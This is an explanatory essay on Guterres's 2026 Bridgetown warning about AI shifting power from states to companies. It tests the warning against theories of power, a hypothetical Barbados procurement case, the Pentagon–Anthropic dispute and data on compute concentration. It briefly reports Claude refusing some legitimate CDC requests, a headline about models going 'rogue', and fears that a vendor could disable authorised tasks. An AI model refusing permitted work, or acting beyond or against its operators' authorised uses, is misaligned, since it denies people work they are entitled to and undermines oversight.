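# Guterres's Bridgetown warning that AI is the biggest transfer of power in human history

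## What Guterres said at Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026, United Nations (UN) Secretary-General António Guterres warned that artificial intelligence (AI) is driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". He was in Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados, for a summit on AI safety. That day he also criticised governments for being slow, repeated his demand for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, and asked countries to agree within a year on a common way of managing AI's risks. The fullest account of the day is a UN news service story republished by allAfrica (2026).

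### The office

Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, has led the UN since January 2017 and leaves at the end of December 2026. CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) describes his decade in office as an effort to make the UN a mediator in conflicts and a forum for governing new technologies, while the major powers increasingly bypassed it. The member states had not yet picked a successor when he spoke in Barbados, according to Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera story.

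A Secretary-General has a large audience but very little power of command. The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, makes him its chief administrative officer, who runs the staff and carries out the tasks that the member states' bodies give him. Article 99 also lets him, on his own initiative, bring before the Security Council any matter he thinks may threaten international peace. By custom he also mediates in disputes and calls meetings. He has no vote in the Council or in the General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, and he cannot make law, impose sanctions or order a company to do anything. So when Guterres "calls for" a framework, he is asking governments to create one, which only they can do.

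Guterres often refers to two UN bodies when he speaks about AI. The General Assembly created both by a resolution in August 2025, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), whose 40 experts assess the evidence on AI. They serve in a personal capacity, and the United Nations describes them as independent of any government, any company and the UN itself. Guterres submitted the names and the Assembly appointed them. The co-chairs, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, joined him in New York on 1 July 2026 for the launch of the preliminary report (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

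The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum open to every UN member state. Companies, academics and civil society can also take part, but the forum cannot make binding decisions. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

### The summit

The UN and Barbados co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, with Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley as the two principals. Three days before the summit, the organisers expected about 150 participants, in person and online, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The expected participants included ministers from Norway and Finland, industry leaders, members of the Scientific Panel, heads of AI safety institutes (mostly government bodies that test AI models), a senior US diplomat and Chinese experts. More than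 250 representatives attended, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua by 谭 (2026).

The organisers planned no negotiated outcome at Bridgetown and kept military uses of AI off the agenda. The main business was Guterres's proposal for a multilateral AI risk management framework. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Gill still thought the timing was favourable. By his count, 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in September, compared with three in 2017. Norway and Finland had already issued a call for control of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), which 32 states and the European Commission had signed.

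Some speakers appeared only on screen. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his own Paris Call for AI Security, and he argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they get access to markets. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" and also that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South.

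The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the Call is mostly a request for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which AI models run, so that every country would have a basic level of compute. Mottley told reporters that participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. None of this deals directly with a transfer of power away from states, a theme that came from Guterres himself.

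### Three appearances in one day

Guterres spoke in public three times on 23 November: he opened the summit, held an on-stage conversation with Mottley, and met reporters with her at the close. News reports ran the three together, but they are better read separately, because a prepared text deserves closer reading than an answer given on a stage. A press encounter with Mottley the previous day concerned the collapse of the COP31 climate talks in Türkiye and was not part of the summit, as another UN News story on allAfrica (2026) shows.

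Guterres opened with risk and inequality. He acknowledged AI's promise in medicine, science, education and weather forecasting, but said the dangers of unchecked digital technology were growing just as fast. He named technology without accountability, capabilities that outpace safeguards, and "power without responsibility". He cited recent outages and cyberattacks as examples of what digital technology can do without adequate controls, and pointed to AI developers who have themselves warned of risks to humanity's existence. These last two points come from EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), which summarises the text the UN published. It adds that Guterres drew on the Scientific Panel's first report for his claim that safeguards trail capabilities.

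Much of the rest concerned countries that buy or borrow AI systems and have little means of checking them. He said their ability to manage the risks "remains deeply unequal". He wanted comparable evaluations, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, though he accepted that national approaches would differ. He mentioned a UN-supported network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions and his proposed global fund for AI capacity. He also cited a Scientific Panel brief, released the day before, on the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages.

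In his conversation with Mottley, Guterres said that power shifted among countries in the past but is now leaving states and their institutions for "a small number of companies and persons". He said the institutions that governments built after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for this shift. He called for a deep reform of global governance and insisted that the UN has the legitimacy to lead it, as the only body in which every country has a seat. As evidence, he said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Dominican Republic Post also quotes him as saying that the postwar institutions "correspond to the reality of the world in 1945", and that the UN, the financial system and the trade system all need reform. The story does not specify where he made these remarks, but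 they are probably from the same conversation because the subject is so similar.

At the press conference, Guterres told reporters that protections against AI risks remain fragmented and that governments too often "are playing catch-up". He issued "a call from Bridgetown" for governments to start talks on a multilateral framework for managing those risks. Xinhua reports that at the same press conference he urged states to develop the framework within a year, under independent and credible oversight, and asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Dominican Republic Post also quotes him calling "for member states to coordinate efforts" and to develop the framework "within the next year". Most headlines used the one-year deadline, which is more demanding than a call to start talks. Governments could begin talks within weeks and have produced nothing a year later, whereas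 finishing a framework by November 2027 would be fast by UN standards.

In what appears to be the same statement to reporters, he said that AI is amplifying the threats to digital systems and that some AI systems behave in ways "even their developers did not always anticipate". He said the aim of heeding the developers' warnings was to make sure the capacity to manage the technology keeps up with it, not "to stop innovation or spread fear".

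It is unclear on which occasion Guterres made the "biggest transfer of power" claim. The UN News account on allAfrica puts it in the opening paragraph, beside his call to member states, without giving the occasion. He made that call at the press conference, so the claim may come from there too. But he described power leaving states in his conversation with Mottley, where a comparison with all of history would have followed naturally. The conversation therefore seems the most likely source, though this is only a guess, and he may have made the claim on both occasions. The opening remarks are the least likely source, because the EconoTimes summary of them doesn't include the claim and a news editor would hardly have left it out. If the claim does come from the conversation, the most quoted line of the day was probably a spoken aside, and it would be unwise to read much into the exact choice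 of "transfer" or "humankind".

It is also unclear where Guterres made his remarks on weapons. He called it "absolutely unacceptable" that a machine should choose whom to kill, and he again supported a ban. UN News places these remarks between its report of the conversation and Mottley's answers to questions about a "kill switch" for foreign AI models, so the conversation is again the most likely setting. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) also reports that he called for action on such weapons at the summit, but it doesn't give the occasion either. Wherever he made the remarks, they were outside the agenda, which excluded military uses.

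The setting of two further remarks is unclear. Guterres said he would advise his successor that properly controlling AI is necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world". When asked what people should take away from the summit, he said that AI models must not develop faster than "the capacity to control their safety", and that AI should narrow inequalities instead of widening them.

### The theme of power before Bridgetown

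Guterres had said most of this before. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, he said the world was "playing catchup", eNCA reported. A year later, in *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, he recalled serious concern in 2023 that "a small group of countries and companies" held most of the technology's power. In Paris in February 2025, he said AI's power rests "in the hands of a few", according to Global Issues' *At AI Summit, diplomats and Pharrell mull destiny of tech revolution* (2025). His worry there was the gap between developed and developing countries.

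Guterres's language got sharper in 2026. In New Delhi in February, he told the India AI Impact Summit that the future of AI must not be up to a handful of countries or "left to the whims of a few billionaires", according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. Until then he had mostly spoken of countries and companies rather than individuals. In Geneva in July, he listed the concentration of power in a few AI companies and a few countries among the major risks, and said that most countries "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures", according to the AFP report in Ajker Patrika. On 17 July he repeated the complaint at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which President Xi Jinping also attended. He said that a technology that will decide humanity's future "must be shaped by all of humanity", according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026).

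On 16 September Guterres addressed the competitors directly, saying that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety" (AsiaOne, *UN chief urges global AI co-operation*, 2026). Six days later he opened the General Debate, the yearly round of leaders' speeches at the General Assembly. He said that territory, industry and finance had historically shaped the balance of power, and that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly determine it now. "This new power is highly-concentrated", he added. *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) contrasted the speech with Donald Trump's on the same occasion. Trump expected the technology to settle the competition between countries: "Whoever wins superintelligence wins". On that view power still passes from one state to another, a pattern that Guterres would describe in Bridgetown as a thing of the past.

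The September speech also contained an earlier version of a Bridgetown line. Guterres told the Assembly that the danger is "technology without accountability: Capability without oversight. Decision-making without transparency." At Bridgetown two months later, he replaced the last item with "power without responsibility".

At Bridgetown, Guterres added a deadline. In September he had asked for work towards a risk management framework with independent oversight, and now he wanted it within a year. The larger change was that he made a stronger claim about power. His earlier speeches described a concentration of power, in which a few actors hold most of it. That can happen without anyone losing anything, for instance when a new kind of power appears and a few firms are the first to have it. At Bridgetown he described a transfer, in which power moves from one holder to another. The losers were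 no longer the countries outside the leading few, as in Paris and Geneva, but states in general, which on the face of it includes the United States and China.

Guterres departed from this view in his remarks on weapons the same day, when he said that two countries and a few companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons. That is the older picture, in which two states are still among the holders of power. The two views are compatible if AI strengthens a couple of states relative to other states while companies gain power relative to all of them, but Guterres did not say this explicitly.

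His description of AI as the biggest transfer of power in human history also seems to have been new. In September he had placed AI in a long history of changing sources of power without ranking it.

### The case as an argument

Guterres made his remarks over three appearances and did not present them as a proof, but they can be arranged into an argument with five premises and a conclusion.

1. AI is moving power from states and governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons, and this is the biggest transfer of power in human history. He stated both halves, though perhaps not in one breath.
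2. Protections against AI risks are fragmented, and governments are running behind. He stated this to reporters.
3. Recent cyberattacks and outages show how exposed the world is, and AI makes the exposure worse. He stated this too. The reader has to supply the assumption that those particular events are evidence about AI, and not only about digital systems in general.
4. Machines must not choose whom to kill. He stated it as a moral judgement. Any link to the transfer of power is the reader's.
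5. Humanity must keep control of its world, and it stands to lose that control if nobody properly controls AI. He stated only that controlling AI is necessary for keeping control. That humanity ought to keep it, and is now in some danger of losing it, he left his listeners to fill in.

Conclusion: states should agree within a year on a multilateral AI risk management framework with independent oversight. He stated this as well.

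Guterres introduced his conclusion with "that is why" directly after the second premise. Readers have to work out for themselves how the other premises lead to it, and some of the missing steps are long. The first premise supports the conclusion only if states still have enough control over the companies for an agreement among states to matter, even as power is supposedly leaving them. The fourth premise has its own remedy, the ban, and a framework whose first discussion left out military uses would not obviously bring that ban closer.

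The phrase "Historic Shift in Power" in the UN News headline suggests another reading, in which the transfer is the conclusion and everything else supports it. The second and third premises would give it little support, since governments can be slow and computer networks fragile even where no power has changed hands. The fourth and fifth would give more, because a machine that decides who dies, or a world that people no longer control, would also involve a transfer of power. But that transfer would be from people to machines, while the one Guterres described in Bridgetown is from states to companies and their owners.

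## What a transfer of power is

Guterres does not define power in any of the reports from Bridgetown, and political theorists have never agreed on a definition. The definition affects whether his claim is true. No AI company can give a government orders, but a company might leave a government with very few alternatives, which only some definitions count as power.

### Definitions of power

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic definition of power in *Economy and Society*, published shortly after his death in 1920. Power is the chance that a person in a social relationship can carry out their own will even against resistance, whatever that chance rests on. Weber thought this definition too vague for most purposes, since almost any advantage can let someone impose their will. He preferred the narrower concept of *Herrschaft* (rule or domination), which is the chance that particular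 people will obey a command. If AI companies have power over states, it is power in the broader sense, since they have nothing like *Herrschaft* over them.

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, wanted something he could measure. In "The Concept of Power" (1957) he proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The amount of power is a difference between two probabilities:

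*M* = P(B does *x* if A acts) − P(B does *x* if A does not act)

One of his examples is a professor who threatens to fail a student unless he reads a certain book over the holidays. Say the student has a 10% chance of reading it without the threat and a 90% chance with it. The professor's power over him in this matter is then 0.8.

The subtraction rules out coincidence. Dahl imagined a man on a street corner who commands the cars to keep to the right. They all do, but they would have done so without him, so he has no power over the drivers. Similarly, a government that uses a company's model every day is not in the company's power if it is only doing what it would have done anyway. Dahl also wanted any claim about power to state its scope, the matters in which A can change what B does. Nobody could test the claim that AI companies now have more power than states, for example, until someone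 specified its scope.

Dahl studied power by looking at who won open disagreements. Two other American political scientists, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, replied in 1962 that powerful people can also keep a matter off the agenda, so that it never comes to a decision. The British theorist Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that one person may shape what another wants, so that the second has no complaint to raise. Lukes's three dimensions of power are winning decisions, controlling the agenda and shaping wants.

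Mottley's complaint in Bridgetown was about control of the agenda. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports her saying that small states often get no chance to give their views when others write the rules that bind them. Power over what people want is much harder to show. If officials in a ministry got most of their policy advice from one company's model, the company might come to influence what they thought worth doing, but proving it would require knowing what they would have wanted without the model.

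In *States and Markets* (1988), Susan Strange, a British scholar of the world economy, defined structural power as the ability to set the conditions under which others must act, without giving them orders. This is the definition that suits Guterres best. She found such power in security, production, finance and knowledge. An AI company sets conditions for others when it decides what a model costs, when to retire an old version and which languages to spend effort on. According to a remark quoted in allAfrica, AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including Caribbean creoles. A company could leave those problems unfixed without dealing with a Caribbean government.

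The drawback of Strange's definition is its breadth. Makers of operating systems and payment cards also have structural power, but few people would say these companies have taken over from states.

Theorists also distinguish power *to* do something from power *over* someone. A weather service that uses AI to forecast hurricanes better has more power to protect people, without anyone having to lose anything. Power over someone always means that a person or group is subject to it. A transfer away from states has to involve this second sense, because a gain like better forecasting would be no reason to warn the world.

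### Creation, concentration and delegation

In a transfer of power, some parties gain the ability to decide what others may do or must accept, and other parties lose it. Several changes that look like transfers involve only a gain or only a loss.

Gaining new power is not in itself a transfer of power. When a company trains a model that finds flaws in software faster than any person could, it gains an ability that no government had before, but no government has yet lost one. A loss may follow if a government that used to protect its networks with its own staff can no longer do so without the company's help, because it then no longer decides how safe those networks are. That loss has to be shown separately, and the company's size and the quality of its models are not evidence of it.

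Power can become concentrated without being taken from anyone, and concentration was the theme of Guterres's earlier speeches. In Paris, according to the text the United Nations published, he wanted to prevent a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", but a country that never had any AI capability has not lost it. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he returned to the theme at the Security Council the day after Bridgetown. He called the issue "a question of power", by which he meant who gets to shape, oversee and benefit from AI. He also said that the makers of AI should answer for their products as the makers of aircraft and medicines do. That is a smaller demand than returning power, since a company that must account for its decisions still makes them.

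Delegation is hard to classify as a transfer of power. A ministry that hires a firm to process benefit claims lets the firm make decisions, but it has only lent its power if it can end the contract and take those decisions back. The loan becomes a transfer when the ministry can no longer afford to do this, perhaps because the staff who knew the old system have left and the records exist only in the firm's format. There is no sharp line between lending and transferring power, and governments may cross it without noticing because no event marks the point when the contract becomes too expensive to cancel.

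States can also lose power that nobody else gains. Strange argued in *The Retreat of the State* (1996) that some of the authority governments had lost in the world economy had passed to firms and some had disappeared. Governments could likewise be unable to control what AI does to their labour markets without Google or OpenAI being able to control it.

### Three transfers the warning could mean

Guterres described a transfer of power from states to a small number of companies and people. Evidence of the transfer would be decisions that governments used to make and that companies, or the people who control them, make now.

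Guterres said that two countries, along with a few companies, hold most of the capacity to weaponise AI, which suggests a transfer of power from the other 191 UN members to two governments. The report of his remark does not name the countries, but he presumably meant the United States and China.

Power would transfer from people to machines if AI systems decided matters that people used to decide, and people could not overrule them. If people can easily overrule the systems, they have only delegated those decisions.

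Fixing one of these can make another worse. If the US government took over the country's AI companies, power would return from companies to a state, which is what someone worried about Guterres's transfer should want. But other states would face a single government that held both the models and the world's most powerful armed forces, and they would fall further behind.

A milder version is already under discussion. In July 2026, US lawmakers proposed letting their government quickly order the shutdown of AI tools that may threaten the public, according to Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Such a law would make American companies answer to the US government. It could also let an official in Washington switch off a service that a hospital in Bridgetown relied on, unless the law exempted customers abroad.

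Keeping power away from machines can conflict with keeping it away from companies. A company that forbids its customers to let a model fire weapons by itself keeps that decision in human hands, but it also dictates terms to armies. A government that removes that restriction regains its freedom to decide how to use the model, and may then let the model make some of those decisions.

### If Barbados bought a frontier model

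Suppose the government of Barbados buys a foreign frontier model to answer tax questions, sort clinic referrals and check permit applications. What could the supplier then make Barbados do?

In the first month, the supplier would have hardly any power over the government. If it doubled its price, the ministries would go back to the forms they had used the year before, and Dahl's difference would be close to zero. Five years later, the clerks who handled the forms have retired and the ministries have built their software around the model, so the government would probably pay. It would accept any price increase smaller than the cost of moving to another supplier, and any new conditions on data or use that were less disruptive than moving.

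The economist Albert Hirschman explained the mechanism in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany's trade in south-eastern Europe in mind. A trading partner gains influence from its ability to interrupt the trade, and the harder the trade is for the other side to replace, the greater the influence. The supplier in this example has gained such influence, but only over prices, terms, upgrades and the quality of service. It would struggle to use that influence to decide how Barbados votes at the UN, since such a demand would give the government a strong reason to pay for the move after all.

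A developer's control over a model also depends on where the model runs. One example comes from a lawsuit between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and it cannot see what users type. The ordinary commercial version of Claude, by contrast, has safeguards that can detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene.

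The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version in 2025 when the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix this. Barbados would more likely get the commercial version than a special edition on its own machines. If it had the same problem, it might have to wait longer for a fix because it has fewer than 300,000 people.

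Mottley made two demands that bear on this. She said yes when asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a lab's models in an emergency, and added that it must be a condition of the sale that the buyer can say "that's it. No more". She also said yes when asked whether a frontier AI lab should have to pay if one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked a bank in Barbados.

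The kill switch would give Barbados back the ability to stop using the model, which would be useful if it starts giving dangerous advice to clinics or an attacker gets hold of it. A contract that kept the country paying for an unsafe service would be a bad one. But using the switch would also stop the referrals and permits, so after five years of dependence the government would hesitate to use it, and the supplier would know that.

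The switch's usefulness therefore depends on what can replace the model: a paper procedure that somebody still knows how to run, a second supplier, or a freely downloadable model on the shared regional chips that participants proposed at the summit. The switch also doesn't prevent the supplier from cutting Barbados off if the model runs in the supplier's data centre. Barbados would need a guarantee of continued service to protect against that, and Mottley is not reported to have asked for one.

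Liability could cover the bank even if it had never bought anything from the lab, in which case no condition of sale would protect it. Payment would compensate Barbados after a break-in. It would also give Barbados some influence beforehand, because a lab that expects to pay for break-ins has a reason to spend money on preventing them. In Dahl's terms, Barbados would be getting the lab to do something it would not otherwise do.

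A Barbadian judgment against a lab with no office or property in Barbados would be hard to collect, because the lab can ignore it unless a court in its home country enforces it. The parties would also argue about whose agent it was, since a customer or a thief might have been running it. The danger does not seem pressing. *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds* (Joseph, 2026) reports that Barbadian regulators found no measurable evidence that AI currently poses a systemic risk to the country's financial system, although they wanted closer monitoring.

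Xinhua reports that Mottley wanted all countries to be able to develop, test and use AI on terms they set themselves. A small customer usually cannot set terms for a large supplier. The Caribbean states might do better if they bought together, because the supplier would have more to lose. Mottley did not seem to expect contracts to be enough. In her view the horse had "already bolted", and reining in the concentration of power would take governments that were prepared to pass laws and regulations.

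### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Barbados fits Guterres's claim easily, since a small state has little power over any large foreign company. If power is moving from states in general, there should be some sign of it when a company opposes the strongest state, as one did in 2026.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

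On 24 February 2026, the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's representatives that he had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Congress created the supply chain risk category for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

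On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments that depended on them six months to do so. Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

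Judges have disagreed about whether this was legal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, though it accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers. By then, government lawyers had retreated from part of Hegseth's order. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

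On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label that the government had applied under another statute. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority thought the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing authorised tasks.

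On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to take it up, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

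Both sides described the dispute as one about power. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues more soberly that an army can't be sure a tool it depends on will work if the vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

Emil Michael, an under secretary, testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed one of the limits. That arrangement would come close to a veto. But the limits were only contract clauses that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and the company could not see how the department used the model.

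By Dahl's measure, neither side had much power over the other on the point in dispute. The department could not get Anthropic to accept all lawful uses, and Anthropic could not get the department to keep the limits. The department switched to OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to iNews24's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean summary of a BBC report. Hirschman's point about replacement explains this outcome better than anything about AI does. When several companies offer similar models, no single company can dictate terms to a large customer. If all of them had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept the limits, force a company to drop them or train its own model.

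The dispute is evidence against the claim that power has already passed from the US government to AI companies. The government kept its military decisions and seriously damaged a company that had tried to restrict two of them. Anthropic refused and stayed in business, but partly because of a federal court, which is part of the state, and constitutional rights much older than AI. The case is weaker evidence about companies as a group, since the Pentagon only went from depending on one to depending on three others.

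### Whether companies hold power only by permission

The dispute suggests a general objection to Guterres. Companies exist because the law lets them. States enforce their contracts, protect their property and license their activities. A state can tax a company, break it up, ban its products or seize it, and no company can do any of these things to a state. On this view, AI companies have whatever power they have because governments have chosen, for now, to leave it with them. The 2005 edition of Lukes's book supports the objection, because in it he stressed that power is a capacity, which its holder may never need to use. A government may therefore have the power to seize an AI company even if it has never done so.

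The usual reply is that a power is weaker if it is too costly to use. The economist John Harsanyi made this idea precise in 1962. He argued that Dahl's measure leaves out costs, and that measuring A's power over B requires knowing what it would cost A to influence B and what it would cost B to refuse. For example, a general who could take a town only by losing his whole army has only a little power over it.

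Press reports show some of the difficulty the Pentagon had in dropping Anthropic. In September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off the company's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) says the withdrawal ended more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. iNews24 puts the delay at about two months and explains that Claude was built into several systems, including Maven, a data platform the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. While the government was punishing Anthropic, other officials wanted its next model, Mythos. In April, White House staff discussed working with the company on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

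These costs were real but bearable, so the reply is weak for a single company with close competitors. It is stronger for the frontier companies as a group. A US government that seized or broke up all of them at once would risk falling behind China, and an administration whose president says "Whoever wins superintelligence wins" would presumably be reluctant to do that. The companies can count on this reluctance when they decide how fast to build and what to release. Still, a government that will not use its power has only lost power. For a transfer, the companies must also decide matters that the government used to decide, but AI development was mostly in private hands from the start.

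The objection is much weaker outside the countries where the companies are based. Barbados can tax an American lab's sales on the island or ban them, but a ban would cost the lab very little. It cannot break the lab up or seize its data centres, which are in another country. The permission that matters to the lab is Washington's. If companies do hold their power only because states permit it, nearly all the states Guterres was speaking for have no part in giving that permission. Any power those states have lost may have gone as much to the US government as to the companies.

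## How far control of AI is concentrated

The number of companies and people Guterres's warning covers depends on what one counts. Most firms that own AI chips do not design them, and some of the biggest owners do not build leading models. Some model builders have a single controlling shareholder, while others have no dominant owner.

Most published figures on who controls AI come from Epoch AI, an American research group. Companies seldom disclose how many AI chips they have sold or bought, so Epoch works from revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports, according to its *Methodology*. Epoch publishes its data and calculations, but a mistake in its estimate of total chip sales would carry over into its figures for who owns and uses the chips.

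### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and that Google's and Amazon's own designs provide much of the rest. Manufacturing is more concentrated than design. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a sales document from a business data company, puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of leading-edge production at about 90%. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

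Epoch converts different chips into "H100-equivalents" so that it can add them up. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a chip that can do 2.3 times as many basic operations per second counts as 2.3 H100s. The totals are approximate because this measures peak speed, and actual performance also depends on the task.

Nvidia's position is weaker than its share suggests, because it depends on a few customers. Four or five of them provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to another Epoch AI methodology page. Two of its big customers, Google and Amazon, also design their own chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled the compute it shipped in a single quarter of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents (Somala and You, 2026, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*).

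Governments have more say over chips than over anything else in AI. The United States restricts which chips and chip-making machines China can buy. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia, and that the export controls make it unlikely to catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep the controls, calculated that if Washington let Nvidia sell China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

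The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). When a worldwide network runs through a few hubs, the governments with legal authority over those hubs can cut others off. Only a few companies make advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them, so export licences give power to a few states. One is the Netherlands, which has never let ASML sell its most advanced chip-making machines to China.

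### Data centres

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* reports that Google alone holds around 25% of all compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share comes from its own chips.

These figures measure ownership, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips that a lab rents as the cloud company's. It also dates most chips from when the chip company books the sale, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches them on.

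Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. Epoch based the estimate on customs records and included chips that China makes itself. An earlier count of known computing clusters, in May 2025, put the United States at about three quarters and China at 15%. Epoch AI noted that Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in supercomputing, now play marginal roles.

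The two methods agree closely on the United States, but the Chinese share is less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data on clusters, warned that the Chinese numbers should be treated as lower bounds because China discloses so little. Epoch's ownership figures also leave out smuggled chips, though according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), smuggling is unlikely to close the gap between the two countries.

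Epoch has also compared single sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. To judge whether a building was running, they looked for vapour above the cooling towers and for blurred fans. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

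The estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that Epoch ranks as the world's largest. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so even the high end would be about 13% of Colossus 2.

The gap between the two sites is probably a fair sign of the gap between the countries but doesn't measure it, because China could spread its chips over more sites. Cottier and Bye also thought that two other Chinese data centres might slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028 (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026). By then, Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should have about 3.7 million if Meta keeps to its plans.

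Which site is the largest depends on the measure. New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had the most electrical power in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so either site could be ahead. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its database covers an estimated 44% of global AI compute, and it could be missing a very large site, most likely in China.

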